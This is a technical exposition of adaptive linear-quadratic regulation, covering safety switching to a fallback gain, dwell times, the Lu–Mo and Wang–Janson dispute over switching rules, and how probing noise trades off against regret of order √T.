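The proof in Lu and Mo's paper on almost-sure regret starts from the fact that the matrix is the product of [I, 0; K, I] and its transpose. The inverse is therefore the product of [I, −K'; 0, I] and its transpose, and its norm is the squared norm of [I, −K'; 0, I]. That squared norm is at most the sum of the squared norms of the blocks, which is 2 + ‖K‖². The smallest eigenvalue of the original matrix is therefore at least 1/(2 + ‖K‖²).

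For a norm of 5, the inequality gives a lower bound of 1/27, or 0.037. With one state and one input the exact value is 0.0371, so the bound is nearly exact. The least informative direction lies close to the combination u − Kx, where the state cancels and only the probing noise remains. Rescaling this combination to unit length divides its variance by 1 + K². As a result, Wang and Janson show, the error in A is close to −K times the error in B when K is the optimal gain. In the scalar example, an error of 0.01 in b goes with an error of about 0.1 in a.

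When the probing noise fades, the guaranteed variance fades in proportion. A Gaussian variable exceeds its standard deviation in absolute value with probability above 3/10, so each new data point has at least that chance of adding a known minimum amount of information in any given direction. This information accumulates fast enough for the estimates to converge. If the gain could grow without limit, the minimum could fall to zero and the argument would fail.

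This calculation treats K as fixed before the newest noise arrives, which is why the fit leaves out the latest transition. But the state check depends on x_t, which depends on that noise. Wang and Janson's proofs remove this dependence by using a check that acts one step later than the one in their printed algorithm, so the state can grow for one more step. Lu and Mo's proof splits the calculation by which gain is in use and treats the newest noise as Gaussian in each case. Within each case the noise is no longer strictly Gaussian, because their check also depends on it. The same one-step delay would fix this.

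### A limit below the optimal gain

Suppose the designer of the scalar example sets C_K = 5. The state stays bounded as before, but the learned gain approaches −10.5 as the estimates improve, and the check eventually rejects it at every step. The fallback then runs forever, and regret grows by 2.6 per step, reaching about 26,000 after 10,000 steps.

More data cannot help, because the check now rejects the gain computed from the true parameters. Even if a is known, a learned gain passes only when the estimate of b is above 0.21, more than twice the true value. The gains that pass are better than the fallback, so this controller performs best while its estimates are still wrong.

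The designer may not know enough to avoid this mistake. The fallback gain −2 stabilises the system for b between 0.025 and 1.025, and over that range the optimal gain runs from −42 to about −1. A designer who knows only that the fallback works would have to set C_K above 42. At a norm of 42, the eigenvalue guarantee drops from 1/27 to 1/1,766. The proof still holds with such a value, but its constants get much worse.

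### A limit that grows, and a check on the input

Lu and Mo remove the constant. Their controller rejects a learned gain at step t if its norm exceeds log t. Because log t eventually exceeds the norm of the optimal gain, the check cannot reject that gain forever. The eigenvalue guarantee now weakens slowly with time, to 1/193 after a million steps, which adds only a few factors of log T to the regret bound.

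The wait can be long, though. The gain that Lu and Mo check is the difference K − K_0, because the fallback is zero input in their rewritten system. For the optimal gain in the scalar example, this difference is −8.5, and log t reaches 8.5 at step 4,915. Until then the controller cannot use the optimal gain, which can add as much as 12,800 to the regret. This amount does not grow with T, so the order of the regret bound stays the same. If b were 0.025, the difference would be −40 and the wait would be about 2 × 10¹⁷ steps.

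They also replace the state check with a comparison between log t and the norm of the learned input. In the original coordinates, the learned input is (K̂_t − K_0)x_t, the difference between the inputs given by the learned gain and the fallback. Lu and Mo (2022) had already used this difference as the trigger in *Safe and Efficient Switching Mechanism Design for Uncertified Linear Controller*, and showed that it keeps the cost bounded even when the learned controller is destabilising.

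Checking the input makes the state bound almost immediate. The system is linear, so the state at any time is the sum of two parts: the state that the fallback alone would have produced with the same noise, and the accumulated effect of the learned inputs. The check keeps each learned input below log t in size. In the scalar example, an input of size log t moves the next state by 0.1 log t, and this displacement then shrinks by 15 per cent a step. All the learned inputs together can therefore move the state by at most

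0.1 log t / (1 − 0.85) = 0.67 log t

which is 3.1 at step 100 and 9.2 at step one million. This holds for any sequence of learned gains, however large, because a huge gain can only act on a state small enough to keep its input under the limit. The gain limit is no longer necessary for capping growth. In Lu and Mo's controller it serves only to keep the data informative.

The input check responds to the control input, which is the action that could do damage. If the learned gain and the fallback produce similar inputs at a large state, the input check does not trigger a switch, but a state check would.

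Units matter here, as they do for the state check. Under the optimal gain, the state in the scalar example has a standard deviation of about 1, so the difference between the two inputs has a standard deviation of 8.5. At step one million the threshold is 13.8, and about one step in ten would still trip the check with nothing wrong. If the engineer measures the input in units ten times larger, b becomes 1, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.85, and false alarms become very rare. The optimal gain then also passes the gain check from step 3 onwards. A suitable constant in front of log t would have the same effect, and a poorly chosen constant could no longer block the optimal gain forever.

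### What the simulations say about the settings

Wang and Janson tested their algorithm on two systems, with 1,000 independent runs on each. The stable system has two states and one input:

A = [0.8, 0.1; 0, 0.8], B = [0; 1]

The system stays bounded without control, so the experiments used K_0 = 0. They also used C_x = 1 and C_K = 5, and each run lasted 10,000 steps. The gain limit, C_K, was about ten times the norm of the optimal gain, which is about [−0.10, −0.48].

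The state check was rarely triggered on this system, but it prevented the worst runs. When Wang and Janson removed it, the controller applied destabilising gains early in a few runs and built up extremely large regret, which pulled the mean regret above the 95th percentile. The median run without the check did about as well as the average run with it, so an engineer who tried the controller without the check a handful of times would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

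The gain check made much less difference. Raising C_K from 5 to 1,000 effectively removed the check, since no learned gain exceeded 1,000. Regret barely changed for the amounts of probing noise that Wang and Janson's theory covers, and with less noise the looser limit seemed to help. They conclude that the state check is the one to keep in practice. This result does not contradict the need for a limit in the proof, because a thousand runs could easily miss the very rare, very large gains that make the theoretical average infinite. Wang and Janson suspect that their formulas for the estimation and prediction errors hold without either check, but they do not extend this conjecture to their formula for regret.

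The second system has three states and three inputs, and is severely unstable:

A = [2, 0, 0; 4, 2, 0; 0, 4, 2], B = I

Here the runs lasted 5,000 steps, again with C_x = 1. The description of the set-up gives C_K = 1,000, but one figure caption gives 5. The larger value must be the right one for the theory to apply, because the optimal gain for the cost weights used has a norm of about 5.2. A limit of 5 would exclude that gain, although it was ten times larger than necessary on the first system.

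The choice of K_0 mattered most. Wang and Janson compared two fallback gains, both of which put every eigenvalue of A + BK_0 at 0.5:

- The better one gives A + BK_0 = [0.5, 0, 0; 0.5, 0.5, 0; 0, 0.5, 0.5].
- The worse one gives A + BK_0 = [0.5, 0, 0; 4, 0.5, 0; 0, 4, 0.5].

With the worse gain, a disturbance in the first state passes to the second and then to the third, growing fourfold each time, although the eigenvalues suggest that disturbances halve at every step. In the third state, it is 16 times its original size after two steps, 24 times after three and four steps, and still 15 times after six. With unit noise and no probing, the mean squared norm of the state settles at about 2,300 under the worse fallback and at 6 under the better one.

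Under the worse fallback, regret rose steeply for roughly the first 200 steps, and more regret accumulated in this period than in all the steps that followed. Wang and Janson explain that the controller relied heavily on K_0 while its estimates were poor. The threshold probably prolonged this phase. With C_x = 1, the threshold at step 200 is log t = 5.3, while the typical size of the state under the worse fallback is about 48. Once the fallback is on, the state stays above the threshold most of the time, so the check keeps selecting the gain that makes the state large. A larger C_x would have given the controller more chances to switch to the learned gain. Wang and Janson tested only C_x = 1 and no state check, so their simulations do not show how much a better-scaled threshold would have reduced regret.

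## Can switching between two stabilising gains make the system unstable?

With one state and one input, a controller can switch between two stabilising gains in any order. Each step multiplies the state by a number below 1 in absolute value, so any sequence of steps shrinks it. With two states this is no longer true. Let L_1 = A + BK_1 be the closed-loop matrix under a learned gain K_1 and L_0 = A + BK_0 the one under the fallback, and suppose that

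L_1 = [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5], L_0 = [0.5, 0; 2, 0.5]

Both matrices have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so disturbances die out under either gain used alone. At every step, the system adds twice the second component of the state to the first under L_1, and twice the first to the second under L_0.

Without noise, a state that starts at (0, 1) goes to (2, 0.5), (2, 0.25) and (1.5, 0.125) if the controller uses only the learned gain, and its size is 0.04 after ten steps. If the controller alternates between the gains, the state goes to (2, 0.5), (1, 4.25), (9, 2.1) and (4.5, 19.1). L_1 doubles the second component while moving it to the first, and L_0 doubles it again while moving it back. Neither gain stays on long enough for the halving to outweigh this doubling. The product L_0 L_1 is [0.25, 1; 1, 4.25], with an eigenvalue of 4.49, so the state grows by a factor of 2.12 per step on average.

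Both matrices can occur in one system of the kind studied here. Take

A = [0.505, 2.02; 0, 0.545], B = I, Q = [0.7475, −1.01; −1.01, 2.5075], R = 100 I

The solution of the Riccati equation is P = [1, 0; 0, 9], and the optimal gain gives exactly L_1. The fallback K_0 = [−0.005, −2.02; 2, −0.045] gives L_0. An engineer would be unlikely to choose this fallback for a system that is stable without control, but it is stabilising, which is all the theorems require.

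### How long the fallback has to stay on

The growth stops if the controller keeps the fallback on for longer. One step of the learned gain followed by t steps of the fallback multiplies the state by L_0^t L_1, whose largest eigenvalue is:

| Fallback steps t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 4.49 | 4.25 | 3.12 | 2.06 | 1.28 | 0.77 |

The pattern is still unstable with five fallback steps but stable with six. This is the reason for a dwell time, the minimum number of steps the fallback stays on after a call.

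The table covers only one regular pattern, and a real controller might use the learned gain for one step, then for five, then for two. To cover every pattern, Lu and Mo use a common Lyapunov function. This is a single function x'Px that shrinks over one step of the learned gain and also over t steps of the fallback:

L_1'P L_1 ≤ ρP and (L_0^t)'P L_0^t ≤ ρP, for some ρ below 1

Such a P always exists if the dwell time is long enough. Because K_1 is stabilising, some P satisfies the first inequality. The powers of L_0 shrink to zero, so the same P satisfies the second inequality from some t onwards. In the example, no P satisfies both inequalities for t = 1, because x'Px would have to shrink while the state alternated and grew.

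In the example, P = [1, 0; 0, 9] works from t = 7. One step of the learned gain multiplies x_1² + 9x_2² by at most 0.87, and seven steps of the fallback multiply it by at most 0.43. During those seven steps the function can rise steeply. From the state (1, 0), where it equals 1, it goes to 36, 36, 20, 9, 3.5, 1.3 and finally 0.43. Six steps are not quite enough for any P. A common function exists exactly when

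(64/9) · 16t² · 4^t / (4^t − 1)² < 1

and the left-hand side is 1.0005 at t = 6 and 0.34 at t = 7. So the regular pattern in the table becomes stable one step before this kind of proof can cover all patterns.

A designer who does not know A and B cannot calculate the necessary dwell time. The controller in Lu and Mo's 2023 paper therefore keeps the fallback on for log t steps, rounded down. This number eventually exceeds any fixed dwell time, and in the example it reaches seven at step 1,097.

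The proof that alarms eventually stop treats each stay in the fallback as one long step. The noise that enters during a stay is multiplied by powers of L_0, which shrink geometrically, so its total effect is at most a constant times the largest disturbance. The proof takes P to be the solution of the Riccati equation, which gives a Lyapunov function x'Px for the optimal gain and, by continuity, for any gain close enough to it. Once the estimates are accurate and the dwell time is long enough, x'Px shrinks by a fixed factor over every step, long or short, apart from noise of order √(log t). The probability that reaching this point takes more than T steps falls like exp(−c√T) for some constant c. From then on the state settles to order √(log t), which eventually stays below the log t threshold.

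### A safety check that prevents the state from settling

A safety check can create a harmful switching pattern by itself, even though the controller calls the fallback only when the state is large. Suppose the example runs under a state check with a threshold of 10 and no dwell time, starting from (0, 8) without noise. The learned gain is optimal from the beginning.

The learned gain takes the state to (16, 4), whose size, 16.5, is above the threshold. Under the fallback, the size then goes to 34.9, 33.2, 24.6, 16.3, 10.1 and 6.1. At 6.1 the check passes and the learned gain takes over, but one step raises the size to 12.6. The fallback then needs five steps to bring it down to 7.8, and the learned gain raises it again to 16.2. This goes on forever. From the same starting point, the learned gain on its own would have brought the size below 1 in nine steps, and the fallback on its own in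 four.

In the earlier scalar example, a destabilising gain caused the hovering and the next refit ended it, but here the controller has nothing left to learn.

A dwell time of seven steps ends the cycle after one alarm. The fallback brings the state down to 3.5, then the learned gain raises it to at most 7.4, after which it decays. A dwell time of two would also have been enough in this run, because the check keeps triggering the fallback while the state is large. But the common Lyapunov function rules out every harmful pattern, including any that noise might produce, only if the dwell time is at least seven steps.

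### Lu and Mo's example with two states

The two-state simulation mentioned earlier, with which Lu and Mo introduced the dwell time, uses the system

A = [0.8, 1; 0, 0.8], B = [0; 1]

with unit noise, Q = I and R = 0.0001. The system is stable without control, so K_0 = 0. The controller uses certainty equivalence with fading probing noise and refits at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on. They compared three versions on the same sequence of random numbers. Without any switching, the controller applied a destabilising gain and the state grew exponentially. With a threshold of 10, a dwell time of one step produced the hovering already described, while with 30 steps the controller called the fallback once and the state settled.

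One step without control is too short because the powers of A allow the state to grow before it shrinks. The state can grow by 44 per cent in one step and more than double in four. Ignoring new noise, it is certain to be smaller than at the start only from the thirteenth step onward, and less than 5 per cent of it remains after 30 steps. Noise alone keeps the state's typical size at about 6.4, so the threshold of 10 leaves only a small margin.

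Lu and Mo show one representative run, in which the learned gain was destabilising at first. The run therefore illustrates hovering around a threshold more than the instability that switching between two stabilising gains can cause. The long dwell time may also have helped by giving the controller time to replace the bad gain. Any 30-step dwell that begins by step 32 includes a refit.

They chose the 30 steps by hand. Under the later rule of log t steps, the dwell time would reach 13 steps only after about 442,000 steps, and 30 after about 10 trillion. As with the thresholds, a constant in front of log t would matter a lot in practice.

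### The dispute over the rule without a dwell time

Wang and Janson's controller has no dwell time. In 2023 Lu and Mo objected that its switching rule does not prevent frequent switching, and that the results are therefore correct only when the closed-loop matrices commute (L_0 L_1 = L_1 L_0).

The objection concerns one step of a proof. In the journal version of their paper, Wang and Janson state that, with probability one, the checks trigger the fallback only finitely often. They write the state as a sum of past disturbances, each multiplied by the closed-loop matrices of all the steps since it occurred. To bound this product of matrices, they group the fallback matrices separately from the learned ones. The product within each group shrinks geometrically with the number of matrices in it, and they multiply the bounds for the two groups.

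This regrouping changes the order of the matrices, which is valid only if they commute. Over ten alternating steps in the example, L_0^5 and L_1^5 each have a norm of 0.63, so the grouped bound is 0.39. The product in its actual order has a norm of about 1,800. Lu and Mo are right that the written argument does not cover matrices of this kind.

The conclusion also fails in this example, so a better proof could not establish it in full generality. The system above, with its weights and its fallback, satisfies Wang and Janson's assumptions, and the cycle can continue forever even with a growing threshold and noise. The states in the cycle scale with the threshold, so they grow like log t. Each time the learned gain takes over, the state is at about 60 per cent of the threshold or more, and one step roughly doubles it, which puts it back above the threshold. The cycle ends only if noise pushes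 the returning state below half of the threshold. That takes a disturbance proportional to log t, while the largest disturbances grow only like √(log t). The probabilities of such a disturbance therefore have a finite sum over time, and a cycle that starts late enough continues forever with probability close to one. Since Gaussian noise can start a cycle at any step, there is a positive probability that the alarms never stop. When this happens, the state stays of order log t, the cost per step is of order log² t, and regret grows faster than T, although the learned gain converges to the optimal one.

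How likely this is depends on the ratio of the threshold to the noise. If the two are similar, noise will break most cycles soon after they start. If the threshold is much larger, noise almost never starts a cycle, but an early bad gain can start one, and it may then continue long after the controller has found a good gain.

Switching can also be safe when the matrices do not commute. Wang and Janson's stable test system has a fallback gain of zero, and its two closed-loop matrices do not commute. But one step without control multiplies the length of any state by at most 0.85, and one step under the optimal gain by at most 0.81. The squared length x'x is therefore a common Lyapunov function with t = 1, and no switching pattern can cause growth. Wang and Janson's claim holds for systems like this one, which may be why their simulations on it agreed so well with the theory. Lu and Mo's phrase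 about commuting matrices describes what the written proof covers, but the result also holds for some matrices that do not commute.

The logarithmic bound on the state does not depend on the disputed step. Its proof uses only the fallback's own Lyapunov function and tracks the state from each time step to the next, so it does not need to bound a product of different matrices. The cycle in the example stays within this bound and shows that the order log t cannot be improved for the rule without a dwell time. The estimates also still converge. Wang and Janson point out that their proof of convergence uses the safety checks but no other property of the gains in use.

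The results for the period after the alarms stop all assume that the controller eventually settles on the learned gain. They include the tighter bound of order √(log t) on the state, the exact formula for regret and the limiting distributions of the estimation and prediction errors. Wang and Janson also note that neither the fallback nor the two check constants appear in any of their long-run formulas, which is true only if the fallback stops acting.

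Wang and Janson's 2022 paper on the optimal rate of regret uses the same rule, again without a dwell time. It predates Lu and Mo's objection, so it does not answer it. Its regret bound relies on the stable event described earlier, on which the gain in use stays close to the optimal one. In the main text, Wang and Janson say this event has high probability essentially because the estimates are accurate. Accurate estimates give a good learned gain, but in the cycle above the check keeps replacing that gain with the fallback.

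### A check on the difference between the two inputs

In Lu and Mo's second paper of 2022, the controller switches to the fallback for t steps when the difference between the two inputs, ‖(K_1 − K_0)x‖, reaches a threshold M. The main benefit of this trigger is a better bound on the cost. In the first version, which checked the size of the state, K_1 entered the bound twice, because a large gain can both move the state far in one step and raise the cost of the input. For large gains, the bound therefore grew like the fourth power of the norm of K_1, so a gain ten times larger made the bound 10,000 times larger.

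With the new trigger, Lu and Mo prove that the long-run average cost is at most

(8(1 + ρ_0)‖B‖²‖P_0‖/(1 − ρ_0)² + 2‖R‖) M² + 8(1 + ρ_0) tr(WP_0)/(1 − ρ_0)²

where P_0 is the matrix of the fallback's Lyapunov function, ρ_0 its factor of decay and W the covariance of the noise. K_1 does not appear. Whatever the learned gain is, the input never differs from the fallback's by more than M, and the bound depends only on M and on how well the fallback absorbs such a push. The proof also does not need Gaussian noise. Independent disturbances with mean zero and a finite variance are enough.

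This trigger still needs a dwell time. In the example with L_1 and L_0, B is the identity, so K_1 − K_0 equals L_1 − L_0 = [0, 2; −2, 0]. This matrix rotates every state by a right angle and doubles its length. A threshold of 20 on the difference between the inputs is therefore equivalent to a threshold of 10 on the state, and without a dwell time the system enters the same endless cycle. Lu and Mo keep the dwell time in this version and analyse it with the same common Lyapunov function.

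### When someone else decides what comes next

A controller that rarely uses its fallback can tolerate a longer dwell time than necessary. Choosing the dwell time is harder when switching is part of the task. In *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026) study a system with several modes, each with its own unknown matrices A and B and its own known cost function. An outside agent fixes the order of the modes and reveals each mode only when the system enters the one before it. The controller chooses the gain in each mode and the time of each switch.

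A motivating example is a patient who may need several treatments in turn. The body responds differently to each, and the physician picks the next treatment after seeing the response to the current one. Switching before a drug has had time to act may cause harm, such as raised blood pressure, while staying too long on an expensive treatment wastes money.

Switching as fast as possible can look attractive on cost alone, so Chekan and colleagues add a safety condition. The expected squared length of the state at each switch may be at most α times its value at the previous switch, plus a constant multiple of the noise variance, where the user chooses α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5 and the matrices L_1 and L_0 as two modes, the system would have to stay in each mode for five steps, because without noise the squared length can still be slightly above its starting value after four steps but is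 at most 39 per cent of it after five. Lu and Mo's rule is less strict about how long each gain must act, because it lets the learned gain act for a single step and sets a minimum time only for the fallback.

The minimum stay depends on how far a mode can stretch the state before it shrinks it. Chekan and colleagues describe this with two numbers, κ and γ. They write the closed-loop matrix as HLH⁻¹, where L has norm at most 1 − γ and the product of the norms of H and H⁻¹ is at most κ. After τ steps the state is then at most κ(1 − γ)^τ times as long as before, apart from noise, so a stay of

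τ ≥ log(κ/√α) / log(1/(1 − γ))

steps is long enough. If the matrices are unknown, the controller has to estimate this number from the same data that it uses to choose the gain. Their algorithm builds a confidence region around the estimates of A and B and solves an optimisation problem that takes the whole region into account. From the solution it obtains both a gain and a minimum stay, and they prove a bound on how far the estimated stay can be from the true one.

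They measure regret against a controller that knows every A and B but also learns the next mode only after each switch. Apart from logarithmic factors, the expected regret is of order

m^{1/4} n_s^{3/4} + n_m

where m is the number of modes, n_s the number of switches and n_m the number of "malignant" switches, which tend to make later switches more expensive. Without malignant switches, 16 times as many switches raise the bound only eightfold, so the average regret per switch falls. If a fixed share of the switches is malignant, the bound grows in proportion to the number of switches and no longer guarantees that the average falls to zero.

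## How much must the controller disturb the system to learn it?

Once the fallback controller stops acting, the learned gain determines the control cost, and the quality of that gain depends on how well the data distinguish the effects of A from those of B. Feedback alone distinguishes them poorly. Adding probing noise to the input helps, but it raises the control cost for as long as the noise is applied.

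### Wrong models that the data never contradict

An earlier example showed that a controller running a fixed gain K can learn A + BK without learning A and B. In that example, the wrong model led the controller to a new gain, and data collected under that gain revealed the error. If the wrong model's optimal gain is the one already in use, the controller keeps that gain and never collects data that would reveal the error.

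For the scalar system with Q = R = 1, the optimal gain is −1.53 and the optimal average cost is 17.1. If the controller instead uses the gain −5, the closed-loop factor is 0.55. The pair a = 1.77, b = 0.244 gives the same factor under this gain, so it fits the data as well as the true parameters do. The Riccati equation for this pair also yields a gain of −5. A certainty-equivalent controller with this estimate therefore keeps the gain −5 forever, at an average cost of 37.3.

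Almost every stabilising gain has a wrong model of this kind. If c = 1.05 + 0.1K is the true closed-loop factor, the pair

b' = −K(1 − c²) / (c(1 + K²)), a' = c − b'K

fits the data and has K as its optimal gain. In general terms, *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) associates two sets of models with each estimate: those with the same closed-loop matrix under the estimate's optimal gain, and those with the same optimal gain. The controller can get stuck at a costly gain when the true system belongs to the first set but not to the second.

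The formula fails at c = 0, where there is no penalty on the input. Certainty equivalence then always targets a closed-loop factor of zero, and only the optimal gain, −10.5, produces data consistent with that target.

Changing the gain also separates A from B. Data from two gains K_1 and K_2 determine a + bK_1 and a + bK_2, and subtracting these and dividing by K_1 − K_2 gives b. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) recovers both matrices this way from noiseless data when the optimal gain varies enough over time. A learning controller can't rely on changes in its gain for long, because they shrink as it converges.

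### Balancing the two costs

With probing noise η_t added to the input, the scalar system becomes

x_{t+1} = (a + bK) x_t + b η_t + w_t

Information about a + bK grows in proportion to t because the variance of the state stays roughly constant. Information about b by itself comes from the probing input η_t. After t steps, the variance of the error in the estimate of b is about σ² divided by the sum of the squared probing inputs, where σ² is the variance of the process noise.

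Let the probing variance at step t be τ² t^{−(1−β)}, with β between 0 and 1. This variance sums to about τ²T^β/β by step T. Each unit of it adds R to the control objective for the input itself and b²P for the disturbance it causes, so probing adds a total of order T^β.

The error in b has variance of order t^{−β}, and the gain error is proportional to the error in b. Because the optimal gain minimises the cost, a small gain error raises the cost in proportion to the square of the error. The added cost is therefore of order t^{−β} at step t and of order T^{1−β} over T steps.

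The larger of the probing term T^β and the gain-error term T^{1−β} is smallest at β = 1/2, where both equal √T. Over a million steps, each is 1,000. With β = 3/4, the gain-error term would fall to about 32, but the probing term would rise to about 32,000.

Bounding the loss by the square of the estimation error gives a better rate. If we could show only that the loss is at most proportional to the error itself, the total loss from estimation error would grow as T^{1−β/2}, and the best balance would be T^{2/3}, at β = 2/3. According to Fisher and Annaswamy, the first regret bound for certainty equivalence, from 2018, had this rate. Mania and colleagues reached √T a year later by proving that the loss is quadratic in the error.

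The constants can be worked out approximately for the scalar system with Q = R = 1 and unit noise. An error of 0.01 in b, together with the error in a that keeps a + bK unchanged, shifts the computed gain by about 0.13. With β = 1/2, the regret is then roughly

(2.34 τ² + 1,024/τ²) √T

where the first term is the cost of probing and the second the cost of the gain error. The sum is smallest at τ² = 21, where it is 98√T. After a million steps this comes to 98,000, or 0.6 per cent of the optimal controller's total cost. Probing that is four times too strong or four times too weak roughly doubles the regret. The designer cannot compute the best τ² without knowing a and b, but a rough guess does limited harm.

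The controller can probe the system without random noise. Fisher and Annaswamy cite a 2023 result by Sarker and colleagues that a fixed sum of sinusoids works as well as Gaussian noise and is more robust to dynamics the model leaves out. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) replaces undirected noise with an exploration reward in the control problem. The method's regret is also of order √T up to logarithmic factors, so directed exploration can change the constants in the regret but not its growth rate.

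### Why a bounded state helps the estimates

The scalar calculation assumes that the gain stays fixed. For a learning controller, proofs use the data matrix, the sum of z_t z_t' over all past steps, where z_t stacks the state on top of the input. Suppose that with high probability the data matrix lies between a lower bound L and an upper bound U. A theorem by Simchowitz and colleagues from 2018, which Wang and Janson use in their 2022 paper, then limits the error in the estimates of A and B to a constant times

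√( (1 + log det(U L⁻¹) + log(1/δ)) / λ_min(L) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here λ_min(L), the smallest eigenvalue of L, measures the information in the least informative direction.

Probing provides the lower bound. While the gain check limits the gain, each new data point has at least the minimum chance described earlier of adding information proportional to the probing variance in any given direction. Statisticians call this a small-ball condition because it keeps the data from concentrating in a small ball around zero. With β = 1/2, the probing variance is at least of order 1/√T over the first T steps, so the information in the worst direction adds up to at least order √T.

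The upper bound comes from the safety check, which keeps the mean square of the state and input at most of order log² t. The expected data matrix is therefore at most of order T log² T. By Markov's inequality, the actual matrix exceeds this by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most of order δ. The error depends on the upper bound only through a logarithm and is of order T^{−1/4} √(log T).

The logarithm appears because the data depend on earlier noise. The proof has to allow for data of every size between L and U, and the logarithm is roughly the number of doublings from L to U. If the state could grow by a factor of 1.575 per step, this number would grow in proportion to T, and the error bound would get worse over time instead of better.

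Large states can still be useful data. In the earlier run with a bad gain, one transition with a large input was enough to correct the model. Cassel, Cohen and Koren (2020) remark in *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently* that a learner could deliberately make the state very large to learn faster, if the definition of regret ignored the cost. Keeping the state bounded allows a proof that holds for every run, including those with uninformative data.

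Cassel and colleagues bound the state by induction over phases. An accurate estimate at the start of a phase gives a stabilising gain, which keeps the state bounded during that phase. The bounded state limits the data matrix enough to guarantee an accurate estimate for the next phase. The induction needs a good initial estimate, so their algorithm first runs the fallback for a warm-up period. Wang and Janson don't need this induction, because their safety check bounds the state even when every estimate is bad.

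### What an accurate estimate costs

Bounds of this kind give rates but very loose constants. In their 2020 paper, Wang and Janson derived the constant exactly. Their probing variance is τ² t^{−(1−β)} log^α t, and for β between 1/2 and 1 they prove that

Regret(T) / ( (τ²/β) tr(B'PB + R) T^β log^α T ) → 1

in probability. This formula contains only the cost of probing. For β = 1/2, they require α > 3/2, so that probing outweighs the gain error and the random fluctuations in the cost, both of which are otherwise of order √T. Exactness therefore comes at the price of more probing than necessary. In the scalar example with τ² = 1 and α = 2, the formula gives about 447,000 after a million steps, compared with 98,000 for the best balance without logarithms.

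In their simulations, the ratio of observed to predicted regret approached 1 on average, but individual runs varied widely. The average converged faster for larger β. As explained in the previous section, these formulas also assume that the fallback eventually stops acting.

The same paper links regret directly to the error in B:

Regret(t) × Cov(B̂_t − B) → σ² tr(B'PB + R) I

Here Cov is the covariance matrix of the estimation errors in all entries of B, and I is the identity matrix. The right-hand side contains neither β nor τ². For the scalar system it equals 1.17, so estimating b = 0.1 with a standard error of 0.01 results in a regret of about 11,700 under this scheme, whether the controller probes strongly for a short time or weakly for a long time. Halving the standard error quadruples the regret.

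The controller can learn the closed-loop matrix with far less disturbance. Wang and Janson show that the error in A + BK is of order t^{−1/2} for every β, while the error in B shrinks only like t^{−β/2}, apart from logarithms. For a scalar system running near its optimal gain, with τ² = 1, β = 1/2 and no logarithmic factor, the standard error after 10,000 steps is 0.0044 for a + bK and 0.071 for b. After a million steps, the standard errors are 0.00044 and 0.022, so their ratio has grown from 16 to 50.

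More probing does not improve predictions of the next state. It makes the estimate of B more accurate, but it also increases the random input that multiplies the remaining error in that estimate. The probing strength τ² therefore cancels out of the prediction error, which is smallest at β = 1/2, the value that is also best for regret.

### No controller can improve on √T

Adding noise equally to all inputs is a crude way to explore. In problems with a finite number of states, it can take exponentially longer than careful exploration. Because the cost function in linear control is quadratic, some researchers had conjectured that a cleverer method would achieve regret of order log T.

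Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, ruled this out. They start from a system (A, B) with optimal gain K and compare it with neighbours of the form

(A − ΔK, B + Δ)

All of these have the same closed-loop matrix under K, since the two changes cancel. But their optimal gains differ. To first order, the optimal gain changes by

−(R + B'PB)⁻¹ Δ'P(A + BK)

so as long as A + BK is well conditioned, the change is proportional to Δ. A controller that stays close to K cannot tell the neighbours apart, and on some of them K is the wrong gain.

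Suppose Δ has size d. To detect it, the controller must depart from u = Kx by a total squared amount of order 1/d², which adds regret in proportion. If it does not detect Δ, its gain is off by about d and its regret is of order Td². At d = T^{−1/4}, the regret is of order √T either way, so no controller can do better on every system in the neighbourhood. For a million steps, d is about 0.03. In the scalar example, that is the difference between b = 0.1 and b = 0.13.

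The lower bound grows like √(m²nT) for m inputs and n states, provided A + BK is well conditioned in enough directions. Doubling m therefore doubles the bound, while doubling n raises it by about 41 per cent. Simchowitz and Foster match this rate, up to logarithms, with a certainty-equivalent controller that starts from a fallback gain and refits at intervals that double in length. Simple probing is enough because the process noise already reveals the closed-loop matrix, leaving only the mn directions hidden by feedback to probe.

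The two bounds agree on the rate, but their constants differ widely. The upper bound contains the norm of P to the power 5.5, while the lower bound is divided by the square of that norm. For the scalar system, where P is 17.1, these factors alone make the upper bound more than a billion times larger than the lower bound. The estimate of 98√T is far from both bounds.

When A + BK is zero, the first-order change in the optimal gain is also zero, and the lower bound does not apply. This happens in the scalar system with no penalty on the input, which is why logarithmic regret is possible there.

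### Removing the last logarithms

The upper bound of Simchowitz and Foster requires δ below 1/T, which adds a factor of √(log T). In 2022, Wang and Janson removed this factor. They used probing variance proportional to t^{−1/2} and proved regret of order √T and estimation errors of order T^{−1/4}. Both bounds hold in probability. For regret, this means that for any probability below 1, some constant bounds regret divided by √T with at least that probability at each large T.

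Wang and Janson begin by tightening the bounds on the data matrix. The general argument above bounds it by √T from below and T log² T from above in every direction, but they treat the directions separately. Along u = Kx, both bounds are of order T. In the remaining directions, the lower bound is of order √T, and the upper bound is the sum of the squared departures from u = Kx, which come from the probing noise and the gain error. If the gain error is small, the upper bound is also of order √T, so the ratio of the bounds is constant and the logarithm disappears.

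This seems circular, because the bound on the gain error assumes that the gain error is small. Wang and Janson resolve it as follows. Let M be the largest mean value of s‖K̂_s − K‖⁴ over a finite range of steps s. M is finite because the gain check limits ‖K̂_s‖. The bounds on the data matrix give

M ≤ C (1 + log(1 + M))² + C

for some constant C. The right-hand side grows much more slowly than M, so M must lie below a fixed number. This number doesn't depend on the length of the range, so it holds for all time and gives a gain error of order s^{−1/4}.

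One step of the argument converts the error in A and B into an error in the gain. This step requires the controller to use the learned gain, so the earlier objection about endless switching also applies.

### What partial knowledge is worth

If the controller knows B, it can find A by estimating A + BK, and the process noise provides all the exploration it needs. In the scalar example, the standard error of a would be 0.0044 after 10,000 steps without any probing. Cassel and colleagues prove expected regret of order log² T for this case. Each phase of their algorithm is four times as long as the one before, and the guaranteed error halves from phase to phase. The regret per step therefore falls fourfold, so each phase adds about the same regret. There are order log T phases, and each adds at most order log T regret.

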